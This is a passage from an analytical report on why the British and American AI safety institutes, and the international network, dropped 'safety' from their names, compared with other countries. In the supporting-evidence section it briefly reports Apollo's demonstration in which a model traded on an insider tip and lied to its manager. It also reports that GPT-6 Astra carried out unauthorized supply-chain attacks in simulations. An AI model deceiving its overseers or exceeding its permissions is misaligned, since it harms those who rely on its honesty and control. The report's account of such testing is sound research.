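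The proposal succeeded at the next meeting, in San Diego in early December. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Kim confirmed that the change followed British-led calls to drop the old name, according to Yoo's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (2025). Kim described the renaming as a way to realign the network's priorities with the rapid changes in AI since the network's launch.

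The British government gave a similar reason in its announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which cites "evolving priorities" and the pace of the technology. The announcement uses "safety" only in the network's old name and doesn't mention risk. It emphasizes public trust, which it describes as vital for AI adoption and business growth. Little in the text suggests that the network's founders had been worried about harm.

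This task explanation is hard to reconcile with what the members had been doing. J-AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese institute's annual report, describes joint testing exercises as the core of the network's work from its second meeting, in February 2025. The members had therefore been comparing ways to measure AI for most of the time that "safety" was in the network's name. The new name describes this work more exactly, but the work hadn't changed much. The failed proposal in July was also explicitly a response to the British and American renamings.

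The command explanation doesn't fit easily either, because no minister had authority over ten governments. Britain had to persuade the others, and it failed the first time. It had good reason to try again, because it was about to lead a network whose name included a word its own institute had dropped. The network's renaming therefore fits Carpenter's theory better than the British or American ones do. But the delegates presumably had instructions from their ministries, so even here politicians may have made the decision.

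### A name for ten governments

"Measurement, evaluation and science" describes what the members do but not why. An American official can support measurement because it shows how far Chinese models lag behind, and a Japanese official because it helps companies check their products for unfairness, without either having to persuade the other. Carpenter and Krause would expect a group with such different audiences to prefer an ambiguous name.

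Members could also keep using the network's old name at home. Japanese government documents from 2026 still refer to the "AISI international network", so the government doesn't have to explain to Japanese readers why a network of safety institutes no longer has "safety" in its name.

The ambiguity let the members agree in San Diego on evaluation practices that governments with very different views of AI can accept. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, publish enough detail for others to repeat the work, estimate uncertainty, and consider how a model behaves in different languages and cultures.

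The members disagreed about whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Suppose a tester finds that an AI model can explain a step in growing a virus. A risk model would set out who might use that help, what else they would need, and how much more likely an attack becomes. Without one, the tester has a score but can't explain why it matters. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't try to measure risk. The 2024 mission statement had nearly settled this question by making understanding risk part of each member's purpose. The new name left the question open, and the testers then had to argue about it as a matter of method.

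It is less clear that the members needed the new name to stay together. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the Trump administration kept the United States in the renamed network. But the United States had already stayed for more than ten months under the old name. In October 2025, with "safety" still in the title, Kim told MLex that cooperation remained strong despite the changes in American policy. An official in Washington might eventually have objected to the old name, but all the evidence from 2025 shows that members got along well enough to continue testing while they disagreed about it.

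Joining the network also commits members to little, since it can't oblige them to do anything. The group met again in Seoul in 2026 and published its first guide to best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. That September, the White House gave American agencies priority over British testers for access to new models, although both countries belonged to the network. A neutral name may have made it easier for members to write a guide together, but it didn't entitle Britain to access American models.

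Names can also be ambiguous by accident. The American institute became a "Center" in June 2025. Kim, the head of a partner institute, took the word as a sign that the Trump administration wanted to be the center of the international network, according to Yoo's *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network* (2025). Six months later the United States handed leadership of the network to Britain. Legislators and job applicants with less information than Kim could easily misread the name too.

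### Australia chooses the word in 2025

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after Britain renamed its own institute and about a week before the San Diego meeting. It planned to open the institute within the industry department in early 2026, to test models and advise the ministries and regulators that enforce existing law.

Australia had no existing institute to rename, so inertia can't explain why it chose the word "safety". An existing institute might keep an awkward name to avoid paying for new signs and answering questions about the change. Australia also knew what its allies had done. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources took part in the Vancouver meeting where members discussed dropping the word, and afterwards described the meeting's purpose as advancing "AI safety science". If the government had thought "safety"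 would hurt the new institute's standing with companies or Washington, it could have chosen "security", "standards" or "evaluation" without having to rename anything.

The word "safety" was easier for Australia to choose because its Labor government, in power since 2022 and re-elected in May 2025, had no predecessor's project to disown. The government had also signed the Seoul statement on AI safety science in 2024, in which governments said they would support institutes of this kind. Calling the new body a safety institute let ministers show that they had kept that promise.

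Germany made a similar promise in Seoul and kept it even later. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. The council seems to have been thinking mainly of cyberattacks, and the British institute was one of its models. The council still put "safety" first in the English name, so the word did not put off these national-security officials. Initially, staff from the federal cybersecurity office cover security, and staff from the agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks cover safety.

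The German debate suggests another way to win developers' trust. Interest groups argued that companies would share more with an institute that was clearly separate from the regulators, and the government has promised that the institute will have no regulatory powers. When South Korea's institute opened, Kim told The Asia Business Daily that it was not a regulatory agency and would not get in the way of Korean AI companies abroad. Kyle said much the same in Munich about the British institute. All three governments told companies that testing would not become regulation, and two did so for institutes with "safety" in their names.

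Australia's choice of name shows only what its government believed in November 2025, not whether the name worked. No leading developer was based in Australia, and the institute was new. Much of its intended work was to help Australian regulators rather than to test models before release, and it could do much of that without any American company's goodwill. Britain had more to lose because its institute was already testing American models before release.

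### Japan keeps the name and adds the security work

Japan is a better test because its institute existed before the renamings and the government has since decided to make it much larger. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office presented its plans in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft on strengthening the institute. According to one slide, which also describes the British and American name changes, leading institutes now emphasize "security" and "standards". The draft proposes much of the same work for Japan but no new name.

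According to the Cabinet Office's draft, the institute had about 30 staff, some of them on loan, compared with around 200 in Britain. It could not evaluate models itself or build its own tools for doing so, and it had not checked models for back doors or deliberate malfunctions. The draft concludes that the institute had therefore produced only guides for companies. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money. The institute's annual report adds that public-sector pay makes it hard to recruit specialists, and that its many partner organizations have different rules for handling information.

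Politicians responded with support. On 19 December 2025, ten days after Britain announced the network's new name, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to build the institute up towards 200 people, on the British model, and to do everything possible for "AI security". She was asking a body called the AI Safety Institute to take charge of security and saw no need to change what it was called. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion. At the exchange rate that the draft uses for the American budget, ¥1.5 billion to $10 million, that is

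8.8 / 1.5 × $10 million ≈ $59 million,

or nearly six times what Congress appropriated for the American center in 2026. The money is a one-off and includes research on robots by another institute, so it isn't a fair measure of annual spending. The plans are also less ambitious than the order. The draft's timetable reaches 60 staff in the first year and 100 in the third.

The new work includes testing whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and sharing information about AI incidents with the defence ministry. Under a later draft of Japan's national AI plan, also from the Cabinet Office, the institute would evaluate powerful models to prevent threats to national security. The institute attracted security officials' attention without changing its name. According to J-AISI (2026), the bodies that oversee it include the defence ministry, the police and the national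 security secretariat.

Japan also kept more of the older agenda than Britain did. In its annual report, J-AISI defines AI safety as including fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The Japanese government added security to this list without removing anything. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to help investigate discrimination by AI in education and hiring, which is close to the subject that Kyle removed from the British institute's remit.

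American partners accepted the name of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute on 29 October 2025, and Dario Amodei met Prime Minister Takaichi the same day. The Trump administration signed an agreement with Japan that included work on AI standards. American companies and officials could easily have avoided a small Japanese body if the word "safety" had been enough to put them off.

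However, the memorandum promises less than the British institute was getting. Anthropic and the Japanese institute agreed to share information, develop tests and exchange views on where AI is going. Takaichi's party wants developers to give the institute their models before release, but the memorandum doesn't provide for that. An American company might be happy to exchange views with a safety institute but more careful about giving it an unreleased model.

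### Canada and South Korea

Canada's institute has a budget of C$50 million over five years and is much smaller than the British one. The two have worked closely together despite the difference in their names. In July 2025, five months after the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, they announced the Alignment Project, which both fund. The Canadian institute also abbreviates its name to CAISI, so from June 2025 until the third American renaming, two members of the network had the same initials, though the S stood for "safety" only in the Canadian name.

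The Canadian case provides little evidence about what happens when a different party takes power. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau in March 2025, but both are Liberals, and a new leader has less reason to remove the work of a predecessor from the same party.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024, under President Yoon Suk Yeol (The Korea Times, 2024). Within weeks the National Assembly impeached Yoon for declaring martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the election that followed in June 2025. The new government kept both the institute and its name. In October, according to Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025), Kim said that the institute would have much more money in 2026 to expand its testing, and that the leading institutes were turning from hypothetical dangers to malicious uses of AI. A year later the Japanese and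 South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, according to Akinai's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

In South Korea, as in Britain, the government that founded the institute lost an election to the opposing party, and interest in security grew. The South Korean institute got more money without changing its name. This is fairly strong evidence that a British minister could have funded an AI Safety Institute in 2025 if he had wanted to. It doesn't show that the Treasury would have been as generous, because the South Korean institute started with so little money that a sharp increase was affordable.

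The institutes that kept the word "safety" are not independent cases, because most of them took it from Britain, and it may never have been a problem for the governments that kept it. They are also a better comparison for Britain than for the United States. The American conservatives who distrusted the word were an important foreign audience for Japan, Canada and Australia, whereas in the United States they ran the government and could close the institute.

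## What the renamings cost with earlier supporters

Japan, South Korea and Australia kept or chose the word "safety" in their institutes' names and still funded the work. Britain could perhaps have done the same, in which case dropping the word upset earlier supporters for little benefit. But the British and American institutes had two main groups of outside supporters, which had always wanted different things.

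Researchers who studied bias, fairness and rights wanted governments to study harm that AI was already doing, especially to people with little power to object. Researchers who studied catastrophic risk and alignment wanted somebody outside the AI companies to test new models for dangerous abilities. The institutes needed technical staff who knew these subjects, so losing either group's trust could also make the institutes worse at their work.

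### Support before the renamings

Many rights groups had given little support that they could withdraw over the renamings. Two days before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners told Rishi Sunak that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. They thought that large technology companies dominated the event and that it focused too much on speculative risks (Cantwell-Corn, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). Damini Satija of Amnesty International (2023) also warned against letting talk of "existential threats" lead the summit. The signatories of Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* include the AI Now Institute, an American research group that later criticized the British renaming.

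In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 essay in *Science*, the academics Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the AI safety field's mainly technical agenda was inadequate. They pointed out that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was more sympathetic. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) welcomed the government's money and attention but asked for an "expansive" definition of safety. The founding documents largely provided one, since they included bias and other social harms. By May 2024, however, the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the new body was failing to show that AI systems were safe. *Safety first?* (2024), which drew on interviews with dozens of people who worked on evaluations, argued that a laboratory test of a model reveals little about a product built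 on it, because safety also depends on who uses the product and where. It added that developers can change a model after the test, and that the available tests were particularly bad at measuring effects on minorities.

They also cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the institute the early access it requested. They wanted Parliament to empower the institute to demand access and block dangerous releases. Nine months before the renaming, one of the institute's better-informed critics already considered it too narrow and too weak.

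After its experiment on biased career advice, the AI Safety Institute announced in February 2024 that its work on society would concentrate on psychological effects and on how AI influences what people believe. Researchers had already started to move on from bias to other subjects when Kyle excluded it a year later.

The researchers who worried about loss of control had more to lose, because the institute had given them direct access to ministers. Three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, helped prepare demonstrations for the Bletchley summit. In Apollo's demonstration, a language model managed shares for an imaginary company close to bankruptcy and was given an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its manager asked whether it had inside information.

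### The complaints and the replies

Critics in Britain first objected to the exclusion of bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about it, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and thought neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

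UKAuthority printed Birtwistle's criticism next to Ian Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start. Hogarth overlooked the original remit, so his claim doesn't answer Birtwistle. Kyle gave a better reply when he assured Parliament that other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was more concerned about the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. She argued that the most advanced models are themselves a threat to national security when armed forces use them, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared it would test the systems superficially "under the banner of security" and declare them fit for use too early. She wanted evaluators whom industry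 partnerships could not influence.

The institute can partly answer Khlaaf's criticism. Its 2024 policy was never to designate a system as "safe", the kind of approval Khlaaf feared. It has also published results unfavorable to its partners. In September 2026, for example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. But since the renaming it has announced new or closer partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. Military use doesn't appear in any title on its list of research posts, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly it has examined the systems that worried Khlaaf.

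The Center for AI Policy had criticized Britain for narrowing its focus to misuse, but it shared few of Birtwistle's interests, since it conceded that people could debate "the merit of preventing bias". It also thought the word "safety" had become a problem, because some people now took it to include emotional harm, a very partisan subject. It told American policymakers that copying the British name would be fine, and that they shouldn't waste time debating it as long as their institute still worked on both misuse and technical failures.

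Britain did well by that standard, since the institute's work on loss of control grew. The government could have avoided much of this criticism by adding a sentence or two about that work to its press release.

In the United States, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka saw the new name as a choice between two visions of government's role, one emphasizing long-term risk and public accountability and the other emphasizing innovation, speed and international competition. They based this partly on the public comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. By their count, 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported faster development with few restrictions, a position very few civil-society groups took.

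The comments are limited evidence because people wrote them about the Action Plan before Lutnick renamed the institute, and those who respond to a consultation are not a representative sample. By the same count, most submissions from large technology companies did not take the accelerationist position. The old institute also had little power to hold anyone accountable, since its testing agreements were voluntary.

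Lutnick's statement is a partial reply. CIO Dive quoted it as saying the center would look for vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so he had not limited it to foreign rivals. MacKenzie reported that Brad Carson, who had welcomed the change as continuity, said lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority. Carvão and his co-authors had asked for more openness about how the center set standards. Their criticism became more convincing a year later, when the center stopped publishing its test results.

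Carson had been similarly calm about Britain. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", he said in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He said this before Kyle's speech, so he was expressing a hope about the institute, not judging what it did next.

The new British name also disappointed people who had never much liked the old one. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using AI. Other critics accused the institute of giving too little attention to risk, but Bhatti complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government was "doubling down" on a narrow set of risks.

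### What the figures show

Complaints harm an institute when people stop cooperating with it, applying to it or using its work. The available figures cover only part of this harm.

| | Before the renaming | After it |
|---|---|---|
| British technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (2026) |
| British research grants | £8.5 million promised for "systemic safety" | £5 million Challenge Fund; £27 million for alignment, partly from partners |
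| British posts labelled "Human Influence" | 1 of 25 | 4 of 72 |
| British posts labelled "Control" | None of 25 | 4 of 72 |
| British posts with "bias" in the title | None | None |
| American consortium members | More than 290 (December 2024) | More than 280 (May 2026) |
| Job applications, and reasons for leaving | No published figures | No published figures |

The systemic safety grants supported research on protecting society and its infrastructure as AI spreads. Think Digital Partners (2024) reported that the institute planned about 20 grants of up to £200,000 in a first phase worth £4 million. The institute announced 20 grants in April 2025 and kept "safety" in the programme's title (AI Security Institute, *Strengthening AI resilience*). These awards are only weak evidence that the renaming did no harm, because applications had closed in November and the institute had planned to choose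 the winners by the end of January, before it was renamed. What happened to the other £4.5 million is unclear. The Challenge Fund, which the UK government opened to researchers and non-profits in March, was about the right size to replace it.

The alignment grants are a better test because researchers applied for them after the institute was renamed. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which about one in thirteen succeeded. Researchers may accept money from a body they don't entirely trust, and there was no equivalent fund under the old name. Still, that many applications make it unlikely that the field had given up on the institute.

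The post counts come from the index on the institute's website, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026. The share of posts about how AI influences people hardly changed, from 4% before the renaming to just under 6% afterwards. These figures are approximate because some posts have no topic label. Titles can also be misleading. For example, the career-advice experiment appeared under the title "Our approach to evaluations".

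The "Safety Cases" label appeared on three posts, the last on 10 February 2025, four days before Kyle's speech. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute published an example in May 2025 but labelled it "Red Team", the term for staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses. At least some of the safety case work therefore continued under a different label.

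Work on social harms also continued, but on different subjects. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a new societal resilience team that planned to study which groups were most vulnerable to AI's social risks and to monitor AI in healthcare and the justice system. This research could easily uncover discrimination, but it offers little to someone who wants the institute to check each new model for bias, as researchers had begun to do in 2023.

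The American consortium had more than 200 members when NIST launched it in February 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives a figure of more than 290 by that December, when members first met in person. The later figure is more than 280, but membership may not have fallen, because the NIST announcement uses that figure when it describes how the consortium began. If membership did fall, and "more than 290" meant 291 to 299 and "more than 280" meant 281 to 289, between 2 and 18 members left, or at most about 6%. NIST had closed the consortium to new members by December 2024, so departures would have lowered the total even if other organizations wanted to join.

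Membership is a poor measure of support because an organization could have stopped taking part long ago and still appear in the total. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, since NIST published a summary of the December 2024 meeting. In 2026 NIST asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's new purpose. The number who refuse would be a much better measure of lost support.

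The word "bias" remained in the name of one of the consortium's six new task groups, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". The group works with IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, on problems such as misinformation, faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. It aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. "Bias" therefore had a different meaning and a different audience here than in the discrimination research that NIST had once encouraged.

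### Staff and recruits

Britain's AI Security Institute kept its best-known researchers after the renaming, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, who led its work on society. It also still listed Yoshua Bengio as an adviser. It had £66 million a year and access to unreleased models, which probably mattered more to most technical recruits than a word in its name.

The AI Security Institute also continued to recruit from both groups of supporters. In a 2026 advert for its Human Influence team, reproduced on a site for AI safety careers, the institute invited applicants to study manipulation, deception and risks to "human agency and wellbeing", and described the purpose as the "safe and responsible development" of AI. Someone who had hoped to work at a safety institute would have found little to object to in this. However, the institute's figures would not include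 people who saw the word "security" and never opened the advert.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is an example of a more visible loss. In 2025 Kyle told it to focus on defence but did not rename it. Staff complained in a letter that their leaders had taken no meaningful action on their concerns. DIGIT reported that the chief technology officer left in May and two co-directors, Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, left in July. The chief executive, Jean Innes, then resigned too. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, a staff member said that Innes's departure alone would not fix the institute.

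The comparison suggests that changing researchers' work is riskier than changing their employer's name. The Turing Institute had worked on health and the environment as well as security, and Kyle was asking it to prioritise security. Most researchers at the AI Security Institute could carry on with their projects. The Turing Institute also had management problems, so the push towards defence can't explain every departure.

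At least some of the American institute's supporters cared about its staff rather than its name. In February 2025, before the institute was renamed, its staff were threatened with layoffs. An article in Lawfare argued that losing NIST's newer staff would damage the country's lead in AI, because some of them had helped to build that lead. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Fortune (2025) that the government was "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". Only days earlier, his group had written that the institute's name wasn't worth arguing about.

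The layoffs were much smaller than NIST had planned, but recruits could still see how insecure the jobs were. The removal in 2026 of Collin Burns, whom Mitchell (2026) describes in *SCOOP* as a former Anthropic researcher, gave them another reason for caution. Nobody has published how many people applied to the center before and after these events. A fall in applications would also be hard to attribute to the new name, because so many other things might have put people off.

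### How people respond to the two words

Kyle claimed that the new British name matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He gave no evidence for this, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed large surveys of AI terminology, and tests of whether people understand it, among the projects researchers should undertake.

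Polls have generally asked about "safety" and "security" together. In a Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report majorities for keeping the rules in every main group of respondents. The result shows that neither word puts many people off when the two are combined, but not which word people prefer.

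The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) examined wording more carefully. It asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies and varied the alternatives to see whether opinions held. Required safeguards won every time, including by 66% to 21% against a ban on more powerful systems. But the poll described the safeguards as "safety and security measures", so it can't show whether voters respond differently to "safety" and "security" either.

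A simple experiment could. Pollsters would describe the same institute to everyone, call it a safety institute for a random half and a security institute for the rest, and compare how much each half trusted it. A poll of about 1,000 people would probably be too small. The AI Policy Institute's margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample. Halving the sample multiplies the margin by √2, and comparing the two halves multiplies it by √2 again:

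4.2 × √2 × √2 = 8.4 points.

The experiment would miss any effect much smaller than that. It would also survey the wrong people, because an institute's work depends far more on a few thousand researchers than on voters. Sending researchers job adverts that differ only in the institute's name would be more informative.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes fairly close to the subject. It tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people, comparing distant catastrophes with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. It did not compare the words "safety" and "security".

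Weak evidence suggests that American politics has changed what "AI safety" means to people. Safe to Say, an anonymous service that advises campaigners on wording, tells them to avoid "AI safety" as a label because it is becoming partisan. It recommends talking about "standards" instead, and even comparing AI with industries that must meet "safety standards". If the advice is sound, Lutnick chose a word that both parties like when he chose "standards", and "safety" is more of a problem as the name of a movement than as a description of what people want.

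The word "safety" has also lasted in ordinary use. Griffin's headline still referred to the "UK AI Safety Institute" about 13 months after Kyle renamed it. Mitchell, writing for a conservative news site, called the American center a "Federal AI Safety Org" about 13 months after Lutnick removed the word from its name. Some people evidently still find "safety" the easiest way to explain what these bodies do.

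### Which beliefs changed, and why

The clearest loss was to the institutes' moral reputation. In Britain, groups concerned with bias and rights lost a promise that ministers had made in 2023. Kyle announced the new name and the removal of bias from the institute's remit together, so their effects are hard to separate, but Birtwistle and Dudfield objected mostly to the removal. Kyle would probably have faced similar criticism if he had removed bias but kept the name AI Safety Institute.

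The American dates make it easier to separate the effect of the new name from the effect of the policy change. NIST removed fairness from its research agreements in March 2025, and Lutnick announced the new name in June. Researchers who had joined the consortium to work on discrimination therefore had a reason to leave three months before the institute became a center. The new name didn't cause the policy change, though it may have made more people aware of it.

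Judging by staff numbers and grant applications, technical reputation held up well in Britain. The July 2026 testing incident damaged it, apparently more than the renaming did. In the United States, the threat of dismissals and the removal of a director gave skilled people stronger reasons to stay away than the word "standards" in the center's new name did. These losses came from political control over the center, which the White House could have exercised whatever the center was called.

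Procedural reputation also suffered mostly in the United States. Outsiders trying to judge whether the center treats companies fairly could see little of the consortium's work even before the renaming, and a year after it they also lost access to the center's test reports. Britain has published more, but Kyle decided to share some results only with allies, so outsiders have to take part of its testing on trust too.

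Performative reputation is the belief that an institute can do its job. In 2024, before the renaming, the Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that voluntary tests could keep anyone safe. The new name did not change the legal powers of the British government's institute. By the end of 2025, its supporters could point to more tests and more staff, but critics could still object that developers were free to refuse testing.

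The name alone could have done the most harm among people who knew little else about the institutes. A specialist could read the research agenda and find that work on alignment had grown, but a graduate student choosing where to apply might see only that Britain had replaced "safety" with "security", assume that the institute now worked for the intelligence services, and take a job at an AI company instead. Neither institute has published a survey of people who considered applying and decided against it.
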